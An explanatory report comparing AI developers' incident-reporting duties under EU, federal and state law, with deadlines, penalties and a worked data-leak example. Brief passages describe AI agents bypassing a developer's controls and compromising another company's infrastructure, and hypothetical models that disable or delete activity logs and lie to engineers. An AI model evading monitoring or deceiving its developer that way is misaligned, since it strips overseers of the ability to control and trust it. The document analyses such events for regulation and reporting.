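# Incident-reporting duties for AI developers and how they fit with existing regulation

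## What a reporting duty consists of, and which ones already applied to AI developers

An incident-reporting duty is a legal obligation to tell a named body about a defined kind of event within a set time. Nuclear plants, airlines, hospitals and drug makers have long reported accidents to governments, and the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have now written such duties for companies that develop artificial intelligence. Older laws already required those companies to report some events. A firm that runs a chatbot also holds personal data, operates computer networks, distributes software and may have public shareholders, and each of those activities carries its own reporting duty. If legislators write a new duty without regard to the old ones, a company may have to send the same facts to several offices, or may be unable to obey one rule without breaking another. An event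 that a government would badly want to know about may also fall under no rule at all. Repeated reporting is already a familiar complaint in European cybersecurity law. In a presentation to member states, circulated as the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), the European Commission acknowledged that a company may have to report one event to different authorities in several countries.

### The parts of a duty

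A reporting duty has seven parts: which person or company must report, which events must be reported, how much time is allowed and when it starts, who receives the report, what the report must contain, how the recipient may use it, and the penalty for failing to report.

Article 33 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, contains most of these elements. GDPR.eu's *General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)* reproduces the article, which places the duty on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. A "processor", which handles data on a controller's behalf, has to notify only the controller. The controller must report a personal data breach to the national data protection authority unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. It must do so within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach,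 where feasible, and give reasons if it takes longer. The report must describe the breach, with the approximate number of people and records where possible, name a contact, and set out the likely consequences and the countermeasures. The controller may send these details in phases. It must also keep a record of every breach, reportable or not, so that the authority can check compliance.

When a reporting deadline starts can matter more than how long it is. Suppose engineers at an AI company notice odd network traffic on a Monday and confirm on Wednesday that an intruder has copied customer records. Three weeks later the directors conclude that the loss matters to investors. Legiscope, a compliance vendor, describes awareness under the GDPR as reasonable certainty that an incident has compromised personal data, which comes after first detection but before the end of an investigation. On that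 reading, the GDPR's 72 hours run from Wednesday. Public companies in the United States announce important events on Form 8-K, and its Item 1.05 allows four business days. Loeb & Loeb's *SEC Director of Corporate Finance Issues Guidance on Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents* counts those days from the date on which the company deems the event material, meaning important to investors, so they begin nearly three weeks after the GDPR deadline has passed. The directors cannot delay that decision at will, because Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident* warns that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which issued the rule, requires a prompt assessment.

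Some laws set two deadlines for the same report. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which deals with technology failures at European financial firms, a firm must report an incident within four hours of classifying it as "major" and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. A bank that classifies an incident as major 22 hours after becoming aware of it therefore has two hours to report it, not four.

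Reporting duties differ in whether they require harm to have already happened. Article 23 of NIS2, the EU directive on the security of networks and information systems, requires organisations to report incidents that have caused, or are capable of causing, severe operational disruption or financial loss to the organisation or considerable damage to others (EUR-Lex, 2022). An intrusion that compromised a server but did no damage can therefore be reportable. An attack that failed altogether is a near miss, an event that could have caused reportable harm but did not. Article 30 makes reporting near misses voluntary and allows even organisations outside the directive's scope to do so, though national authorities may deal with mandatory reports first.

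The rules on how a report may be used affect how frank a company will be. NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's regulation on the security of hardware and software products, both provide that the mere act of notifying does not increase a company's liability. This protection is narrow, since a regulator can still pursue the security failure behind the report. Under the Cyber Resilience Act (text at EUR-Lex), the team that receives a report must also give the market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act, whatever information they need for their work. A manufacturer that reports an attack to get technical help may therefore also be informing its enforcer. A Form 8-K has no restriction on use, because it is public from the moment it is filed.

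Laws usually set out penalties in a separate article from the reporting duty. According to Eduverse's *NIS2 Directive (Directive (EU) 2022/2555)*, each country must set the maximum fine for breaching the NIS2 reporting duty to at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover for organisations the directive classes as "essential", and at least €7 million or 1.4% for those it classes as "important", whichever is higher in each case.

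### What a report is for

A legislator can set these parts sensibly only after deciding what the report is for. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed reporting systems in nine US industries, from nuclear power to pesticides, and put the policy goal first in their framework. They distinguish two goals, learning from past events and holding companies to account. Their framework doesn't include a reporting deadline, perhaps because neither goal is urgent. The general duties on AI developers also serve to provide help during an emergency and to warn the people affected or the public, and both of these purposes are urgent.

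If an intruder copies the records of a million chatbot users, a team helping during the attack needs to hear about it within hours, when few facts are known. NIS2's early warning therefore has to indicate little more than whether the incident looks malicious and whether it could have effects across borders. The warning goes in most cases to a CSIRT (computer security incident response team), a national unit that assists organisations under attack. The CSIRT must reply, where possible within 24 hours, with initial feedback and, if the organisation asks for it, advice. *NIS 2 Directive Preamble 101 to 110* adds that reporting must not draw resources away from handling the incident. Researchers trying to prevent similar intrusions can wait a month and don't need the company's name, but they do need the root cause. An enforcement agency needs the name above all, along with evidence of what the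 company did and when. The users need a plain message about what leaked and how to protect themselves, and shareholders need the likely cost.

The purpose of a reporting duty also determines who should report. For enforcement, an agency needs one legally responsible company. For learning from incidents, Wei and Heim favour collecting reports from many people, since different people know different parts of what happened. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, runs at least eight voluntary programmes for separate groups such as pilots, dispatchers, technicians and air traffic controllers.

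Learning and enforcement conflict most directly. Companies will not volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them for it. Wei and Heim observe that systems with both goals are rare in practice, and suggest that a government which wants both may need to build two systems. Their observation does not rule out a combined system, and NIS2 goes some way towards combining purposes by collecting different information at different times. The early warning supports the incident response, and the final report a month later supplies the root cause. Every three months, national contact points also send ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, anonymised and aggregated data that others can learn from. Staging the reports deals with the timing, but it does less for a company that fears the recipient, because a member state may have the reports go to the same authority that supervises the company.

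### Four kinds of event

"AI incident" can mean several things, and the applicable law depends on which one has happened. Under the definition ENISA uses, a cybersecurity incident is an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or of services that run over networks. This includes hacking, but also a faulty software update that takes a service offline. A personal data breach is a security failure in which information about identifiable people is lost, altered or exposed. It doesn't require an attack, so a bug that shows one user another user's chat history is enough.

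"AI safety incident" has no settled definition. Roughly, it is an event in which an AI system's behaviour, or someone's use of it, harms people or comes close to doing so. Definitions differ on whether near harm counts. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, includes near harm, while the OECD and the EU's AI Act define their terms by harm that has occurred. Wei and Heim count near misses but exclude attacks by outsiders on AI systems, which they treat as security incidents. A company that keeps one internal log of "AI incidents" will therefore record events that some of its regulators have no interest in, and may omit others they want.

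The theft of model weights meets some of these definitions more clearly than others. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever copies them can run the model without the developer's permission or safeguards. The theft is a cybersecurity incident under ENISA's definition because it breaches confidentiality. It is not ordinarily a personal data breach, because weights are not records about people, although a lawyer could argue otherwise since models can memorise fragments of their training text. If an AI safety incident requires actual harm, the theft does not qualify until somebody uses the stolen model to cause harm.

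These kinds of event often coincide. An intruder who copies a developer's chat logs and model weights has caused a cybersecurity incident, a data breach and a weight theft. But an AI safety incident can also happen without a security failure, as when a chatbot encourages a user to harm himself. The same event can also be of different kinds for different companies. According to a CNA explainer on US disclosure law, OpenAI said in July 2026 that rogue AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) had bypassed its internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. For Hugging Face this was a familiar kind of cybersecurity incident, except that the intruders were AI agents. For OpenAI it was mainly a failure to control its own agents, which legislators did not have in mind when they wrote the laws on hacking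 and data breaches.

### The general duties and how far they reach

Six general reporting duties apply to frontier developers (companies that train the most capable general-purpose models) or to their customers, regardless of any AI law.

| Duty | Trigger | Clock | Recipient | Does it normally reach a frontier developer? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US state breach-notification laws | Security breach that exposes certain types of personal information | Differs by state | The people affected and, in some cases, regulators | Yes, if it holds data of those types | CNA |
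| SEC Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | Cybersecurity incident that the company determines to be material | Four business days from that determination | The public, through a filing with the SEC | Only if it is a public company | Morrison Foerster |
| GDPR Article 33 | Personal data breach, unless unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk | 72 hours from awareness, where feasible | National data protection authority | Yes, as controller of its EU users' data | GDPR.eu |
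| NIS2 Article 23 | Incident that has caused or could cause severe disruption or financial loss, or considerable damage to others | 24 hours (early warning) and 72 hours (notification) from awareness; final report one month after the notification | CSIRT or competent national authority | Only through a listed service, such as cloud computing | EUR-Lex |
| DORA | Major technology-related incident at a financial firm | Four hours from classification as major, and at most 24 hours from awareness | The financial firm's competent authority | No; the duty falls on the financial firm | Taylor Wessing |
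| Cyber Resilience Act Article 14 | Actively exploited vulnerability in a product, or severe incident affecting its security | 24 hours and 72 hours from awareness; final report 14 days after a fix is available (vulnerability) or one month after the notification (incident) | CSIRT and ENISA, through one platform | Yes for software that users install; generally no for software they only reach remotely | EUR-Lex |

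All 50 US states have a breach-notification law, but Congress has passed no comprehensive federal one. Federal statutes cover particular sectors such as health care and finance, and CIRCIA, a separate law, provides for cyber incident reports from critical infrastructure operators. The state laws protect only certain types of personal information, so a leak of chatbot conversations is not reportable merely because the conversations were private. Requirements also differ by state, so the developer has to establish both what the users typed and where they live to determine whom it must notify.

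Item 1.05 applies to publicly traded companies such as Alphabet and Meta. A privately financed developer, as OpenAI and Anthropic have been, is not covered until it goes public, however serious the incident. A public company that considers an incident immaterial can still disclose it voluntarily under Item 8.01 of the same form, which sets no deadline. If an Item 1.05 filing is missing facts, the company must amend it within four business days of establishing them, according to Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025).

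This rule may not last. In SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S K* (2026), financial trade associations urged the SEC to rescind Item 1.05, arguing that older, more general disclosure rules deal adequately with material incidents. LexBlog reports that efforts to rescind the cybersecurity rules continue, and that the Republican-appointed commissioners opposed the rules when the SEC adopted them in 2023. Companies were still filing in 2026, however. *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a data vendor's guide, cites a 25 June report by River Financial Corp, which the company then amended three times. In mid-September, CNA described the four-day rule as current law.

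The GDPR applies to developers outside Europe that offer their services to people there, and their reporting duties depend on their role. A company that runs its own chatbot is normally the controller of its users' data and reports breaches to the data protection authority. If it also supplies a model to a business that uses it to process customer data, it is typically a processor of that data and must notify the business, which then decides whether to report. A developer can have both roles in a single breach if the breach exposes both sets of data.

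The 72-hour limit is still the law. The 96-hour limit that articles now often mention comes from the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025. The package would also raise the threshold for reporting, so that companies report to the authority only breaches likely to result in a high risk to people. Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* reports that the EU's data protection bodies supported both changes in February 2026. If adopted, the changes would take effect only once a planned single reporting portal is ready. Taylor Wessing gives a timetable for the portal of up to 18 months from the law's entry into force, with a possible extension to 24.

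NIS2 is harder to apply to an AI developer. It covers organisations in listed sectors, and the digital infrastructure list that Prighter reproduces includes cloud computing providers, data centre providers and content delivery networks, but not developers of AI models. Google, Microsoft and Amazon are covered through their cloud businesses. For a company that only sells access to a model over the internet, coverage depends on whether that service counts as cloud computing, which *The NIS 2 Directive, Final Text* describes as on-demand administration of, and broad remote access to, a scalable and elastic pool of shareable computing resources. A customer who sends prompts to a model certainly uses such a pool, but it is doubtful that the customer administers any of it, and a developer could reasonably argue either side. Because NIS2 is a directive, it takes effect through national legislation,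 so the answer may also vary between countries. A cloud provider with no establishment in the EU must appoint a representative in a country where it offers services, and if it doesn't, any country it serves may take legal action against it.

DORA affects developers indirectly. If a model that a bank relies on fails and the bank classifies the failure as a major incident, the bank has hours to report it, but the developer has most of the facts. The bank can get them in time only if its contract requires the developer to provide them.

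The Cyber Resilience Act is the newest of the six. Ireland's NCSC's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* confirms that its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, more than a year before the rest of the product rules. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* summarises the Commission's guidance of July 2026, under which the Act covers software that users obtain and run on their own side, such as a phone app, but not software that runs remotely and that users merely access. A chatbot in a web browser is therefore excluded, while the same company's desktop app or installed coding assistant is covered. However, the Act also counts remote processing as part of a product if the manufacturer designed it and the product could not perform one of its functions without it, so the servers behind an installed chatbot app may also be covered.

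Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* says the duty covers products already on the market, even those the manufacturer no longer supports. The duty depends on what the company knows, because a vulnerability counts as actively exploited only where there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. The company reports to the CSIRT of the EU country where it mainly makes its decisions on product security or, if no EU country fits, the one where it has its largest EU workforce. A developer that makes those decisions in California and has its biggest European office in Dublin would report to the Irish CSIRT, which then shares the notification with the CSIRTs of the other countries where the product is available.

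All six triggers concern data, networks, products or investors, and an AI model can behave alarmingly without affecting any of them. According to CNA, a company that discovers such behaviour in testing may have no clear obligation under US law to disclose it publicly, unless it involves a data breach, affects investors, harms consumers or falls under a sector-specific rule.

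## The reporting duties written for AI

Legislators only recently began writing reporting duties specifically for AI. Wei and Heim found that, as of July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI. California enacted a reporting law in September 2025, New York in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026. The three state laws define the reportable event in almost the same words. The EU's AI Act contains two separate reporting duties that are easy to confuse because both use the term "serious incident".

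### California's SB 53

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the text. The Act applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so developers can't avoid the threshold by splitting training into stages. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. All frontier developers, large or not, must report incidents.

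They must report a "critical safety incident", which can be any of four events:

- someone accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights without authority, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

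A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys more than $1 billion of property. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from lawful federal activity and from information already public in similar form.

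These definitions are narrow. If a chatbot gives a user dangerous medical advice and the user dies, the developer probably has nothing to report under SB 53. Nobody has tampered with the weights, one death is far below the catastrophic threshold, and a bad answer is not ordinarily a "loss of control", although the Act does not define that term.

The deception category is the only one that doesn't require harm. It could cover a model that switches off its own activity log during routine coding work and tells the engineers that the log is still running. It would not cover a model that openly ignores an instruction or one that deceives a customer, because the deception must be against the developer. Even when the deception is clear, the developer has to judge whether the episode shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and competent safety teams could easily disagree.

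The developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's disaster agency, within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The Act makes the 15-day duty "subject to" the 24-hour one but doesn't specify whether an urgent call to the police satisfies both, so a cautious company would also report the incident to Cal OES.

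Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a secure portal where developers and members of the public can file reports. Under the Act, a report includes four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of the model. It doesn't have to include a root cause or a remedy. A report this brief can alert officials, but other developers would learn little from it. Amending the report later is optional. The Act also encourages voluntary reports about models below the computing threshold.

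Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. Cal OES or the Attorney General may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must also produce an anonymised and aggregated summary each year. Whether or not an incident has occurred, large developers must send Cal OES a summary, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally.

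Only large frontier developers face a civil penalty for failing to report an incident. It can reach $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue to recover it. A well-funded start-up that has trained a model above the threshold but earns little revenue must also report its incidents, but it faces no civil penalty under the Act if it doesn't.

SB 53's whistleblower chapter also contains a second, wider definition of "critical safety incident". It covers all general-purpose models, not just frontier ones, and includes theft of model weights that leads to property loss. This definition helps determine which employees the chapter protects, those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of such incidents, but it does not add to what a company must report.

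### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments replaced the original with a text modelled on California's law. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, they also cut the maximum penalties by 90%. A first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and later ones $3 million instead of $30 million. Commentary from before March 2026 may therefore describe provisions that will never apply.

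The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same computing and revenue thresholds and the same four kinds of critical safety incident as SB 53. A developer must report within 72 hours of determining that a critical safety incident has occurred, or of learning enough facts to support a reasonable belief that one has, which is much less time than SB 53 allows. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's. New York left out SB 53's sentence encouraging voluntary reports about smaller models.

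The RAISE Act applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. Morrison Foerster notes that SB 53, by contrast, has no express territorial limit, so it may apply to developers outside California.

Reports go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which regulates banks and insurers. The office must set up the reporting channel, review the reports and, from 2028, publish an annual summary. It may share reports with other government bodies, and it must consider sending them to the Attorney General, who can sue large developers for failing to report. As in California, smaller frontier developers must also report but face no civil penalty if they don't.

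DFS may be a more active recipient of incident reports than Cal OES. The Act lets the DFS office write the rules needed to implement the law and consider further reporting requirements, including information about what happened after an incident. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that California's agency has no comparable general power, and that DFS has enforced cybersecurity rules for almost a decade. The four-item report in the statute may therefore be only a minimum. DFS will also know in advance who should be reporting, because every large frontier developer active in the state must file a disclosure statement listing its owners and contact details and help pay the office's costs. A company that doesn't file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day.

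### Illinois's SB 315

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, and it also takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the engrossed bill, Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the four kinds of critical safety incident again match California's. Under Section 15, a developer must report an incident to both the Attorney General and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security within 72 hours of learning facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that it has occurred. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger also applies. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), written after the governor signed, gives the same deadlines and recipients.

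Every report under the Act goes to the Attorney General, who also brings the civil actions under it. These can be brought only against large developers, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In New York, the Attorney General sees a report only if DFS passes it on. None of the three state laws bars officials from using a report as evidence against the company that filed it, although all three exempt reports from public records requests.

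SB 315 is best known for requiring large developers to hire independent auditors. That requirement starts in 2028, a year after incident reporting. The audit covers compliance with Section 10, on safety frameworks and transparency reports, so an auditor would not directly check whether a company had reported its incidents. But the safety framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, so an auditor could discover that a company had no working process for identifying them.

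### The EU's duty for general-purpose models

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model carries such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. That is a tenth of the American threshold, so the European duty can cover developers that the state laws do not. Since 2 August 2025 these providers have had to track serious incidents, document them and report them without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures. They report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and where appropriate to national authorities.

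Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). This is far broader than the American definition in one respect, because a single death is enough and the model need not have escaped anyone's control. A biased decision that infringes a person's fundamental rights could also qualify. But the definition has no equivalent of the American provision on deception, so it doesn't cover a model that deceives its developer without causing any of the four outcomes.

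DLA Piper add that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. The wording is especially awkward for Article 55 because it refers to a malfunctioning AI *system* (a finished application), whereas Article 55 regulates the company that made the underlying *model*. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the legal research organisation LawAI, argues for interpreting the duty in light of its purpose. It suggests that uncertainty over the duty's scope may partly explain why OpenAI did not report an incident involving RubyGems, a library of shared code, in May 2026.

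"Without undue delay" is not a number of days. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can sign to show how they comply with the Act, provides the numbers in its Commitment 9. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the deadlines for the first report:

- 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights;
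- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights.

Each period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. The developer must then update its report every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and file a final report within 60 days after that. Developers must report a power cut sooner than a death. An outage can spread while officials wait, and a fast report might help to limit it. The 5-day category, which covers cybersecurity breaches, goes beyond the Act, since Article 3(49) doesn't list them among its four outcomes.

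A developer that hasn't signed the Code must still comply with Article 55, but it has to work out for itself how quickly to report. The Commission published a reporting template for general-purpose models with systemic risk on 4 November 2025, according to the consultancy RSM. Under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large developer, 3% is many times the maximum penalty in any of the three states. The power to fine took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the reporting duty.

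### The EU's duty for high-risk systems

Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or forms part of a medical device. The provider must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules, in each country where the incident occurred. If a recruitment company builds a screening tool on another company's general-purpose model, the recruitment company is normally the provider under Article 73. The model's developer has a separate reporting duty under Article 55 if the model carries systemic risk. A frontier developer that sells a high-risk system under its own name can have both duties.

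The Article 73 deadlines resemble those in the Code but work differently. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, the provider must report immediately after establishing a causal link between the system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit falls to 10 days for a death, where suspicion of a causal link is enough to require a report, and to 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement" of EU law protecting individuals. Unlike the Code, Article 73 has no 5-day limit for cybersecurity breaches.

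Where applicable, the period starts when the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, becomes aware of the incident. If a hospital notices that a diagnostic tool has harmed a patient and takes a week to tell the manufacturer, the manufacturer may have only eight days left to report. It can file an incomplete report to meet the deadline and complete it afterwards.

Article 73 also regulates what happens after the report. The provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The national authority has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures, and national authorities must immediately notify the Commission of every serious incident.

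The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) reports that the Commission missed that date and opened a consultation on a draft on 26 September. The consultation ran until 7 November. The Commission says on its page about the draft that it clarifies definitions, gives practical examples and explains how the duty relates to other legal obligations. The draft covers only Article 73, so it does not settle how a model developer should read the same definition under Article 55.

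The AI omnibus, a set of amendments to the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, so it should have little practical effect before those dates, even if its own starting date has not formally moved. Many guides still give that starting date as 2 August 2026. The delay does not affect Article 55, which already applies.

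### How the five duties compare

| Duty | Trigger | Clock | Recipient | Maximum penalty for not reporting | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident (four kinds) | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life or limb | Cal OES; an appropriate authority for the 24-hour report | $1 million per violation, large developers only | 1 January 2026 |
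| New York, RAISE Act | Same four kinds | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief; same 24-hour rule | Office within DFS; an appropriate authority for the 24-hour report | $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same four kinds | 72 hours from reasonable belief; same 24-hour rule | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General; an appropriate authority for the 24-hour report | $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only | 1 January 2027 |
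| EU, Article 55 and Commitment 9 | Serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk; the Code adds cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay"; under the Code 2, 5, 10 or 15 days from awareness of the model's involvement | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 2 August 2025 |
| EU, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | Immediately once a causal link is established or reasonably likely; at most 2, 10 or 15 days from awareness | National market surveillance authority | Set by each member state | In practice, December 2027 or August 2028 |

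New York and Illinois copied California's definitions almost entirely, including the four kinds of incident, the meaning of catastrophic risk and both size thresholds. George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center considers the three laws a coherent compliance regime, apparently by design. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) likewise describes a common regulatory template. This is right about *what* to report, since a developer can analyse an event once and apply the answer in all three states. But the later laws also copied California's weaknesses, such as the undefined "loss of control". The definitions may also diverge. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. If California's legislature acts on that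 advice, the New York and Illinois definitions won't change with it. The department has no corresponding duty to review the definition of a critical safety incident.

The deadlines did not converge in the same way. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that Hochul had singled out New York's shorter deadline when she signed the original Act, and the amendments kept it. A developer with users in all three states therefore gains little from California's 15-day deadline, because it must already assemble the facts for New York and Illinois within three days. Illinois and New York both allow 72 hours, but they count them from different points.

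California's period starts when the developer *discovers* the incident, a term SB 53 doesn't define. Ordinarily, discovering something means knowing that it has happened, so a strange entry in a log is probably not enough. A *determination* is a decision that the event meets the legal definition, which makes it easier to date, but the company can delay it by postponing a meeting. *Reasonable belief* depends on the facts the company has learned, even if no one has yet concluded that an incident occurred. It also seems to require less than the "reasonable certainty" that Legiscope describes for data breaches under the GDPR, so the state reporting period could start before the GDPR's.

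Suppose that on Monday 1 March 2027 a monitoring tool flags gaps in a model's activity log. By noon on Wednesday, engineers have evidence that the model deleted the entries and lied about it, and that its behaviour points to a materially higher catastrophic risk. On Tuesday 9 March a safety committee formally decides that this was a critical safety incident. In Illinois the report is due by noon on Saturday 6 March, before the committee has met. In California it is due on 18 March if the engineers' findings count as discovery of the incident, or on 24 March if only the committee's decision does.

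New York's deadline depends on how the "or" between its two starting points is read. If the developer may choose between them, the report is due by noon on 12 March, three days after the committee's decision. If the earlier one governs, the report is due on 6 March, as in Illinois. The stricter reading is more persuasive, because a company will nearly always have grounds for a reasonable belief before it makes a formal determination, so the reasonable-belief test would achieve almost nothing if the company could wait. Illinois avoided the problem by leaving "determination" out of its text, and DFS could resolve it in New York by rule.

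## Duplication: several reports of the same event

Two reporting duties are duplicates only if they demand substantially the same information about one event for the same purpose. A second report is therefore a duplicate if the office receiving it could learn all it needs from a copy of the first report and would use that copy for the same purpose as the first office. Counting the offices a company must notify about an event is the simplest way to measure duplication, but it overstates the problem because two offices may need different facts, or the same facts for different reasons. Purpose matters even when the facts are the same, because it affects how frank a company will be.

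The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) uses a looser definition. According to the law firm Wiley's *DHS Calls for Critical Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting* (2023), the department treats reporting as duplicative whenever one company must report one incident to more than one federal agency, regardless of each report's purpose. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies government procedure, drew a finer distinction in a recommendation on overlapping agencies. It relied on a study that avoided the word "redundant", which might suggest literal duplication, and used the term "shared regulatory space" for areas where agencies handle different aspects of one problem.

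*Federal Report Proposes Harmonization of Divergent Cyber Incident Reporting Regimes* (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2023) lists an example of a kind lawyers commonly cite, in which a telephone company's network fails in an incident that also exposes customer records. The company must report the outage to the Federal Communications Commission and the exposed records to law enforcement. Investigators looking into the stolen information could do little with a copy of the outage report, so by the strict test these are two separate reports, and both are useful.

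### A leak of conversation logs

Suppose an intruder copies the conversation logs of 500,000 chatbot users from a server belonging to a publicly traded American developer. The users reach the chatbot through a web browser, and 300,000 of them live in the United States and 200,000 across all 27 EU member states. The developer's main European office is in Dublin.

The developer finds that the logs of 3,000 American users in 30 states contain information protected by state breach laws, mostly Social Security numbers. Twelve of those states also require a notice to the attorney general. The directors decide that the leak is material to investors. The leak is also likely to put the European users at high risk, so the GDPR requires the developer to tell them as well as the Irish data protection authority.

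| Report | Number | Purpose | True duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form 8-K | 1 | Inform investors | 0 |
| GDPR notification to the Irish authority | 1 | Supervise the protection of European users' data | 0 |
| Notices to state attorneys general | 12 | Check that residents get a warning, and enforce state law | 11 |
| Messages to affected users | 203,000 | Let people protect themselves | 0 |

The developer owes 14 filings, not counting the messages to users, and 11 of them are duplicates. The 12 state notices describe the same intrusion, types of information and countermeasures. State forms differ in their details, but the main difference is the number of residents affected, which a single notice could list state by state. A state notice could not replace the Irish notification, though the two look similar. The Irish notification covers 200,000 people whom the state notices leave out, and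 it covers all the personal data in their conversations rather than a few protected types.

If the developer had no office in the EU, it would owe 27 European notifications instead of one, bringing the total to 40 filings, 37 of them duplicates. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, advises in its 2023 guidelines that such a company must notify the authority in every member state where affected people live. All 37 duplicates arise because many authorities apply the same kind of law, not because privacy law overlaps with securities law.

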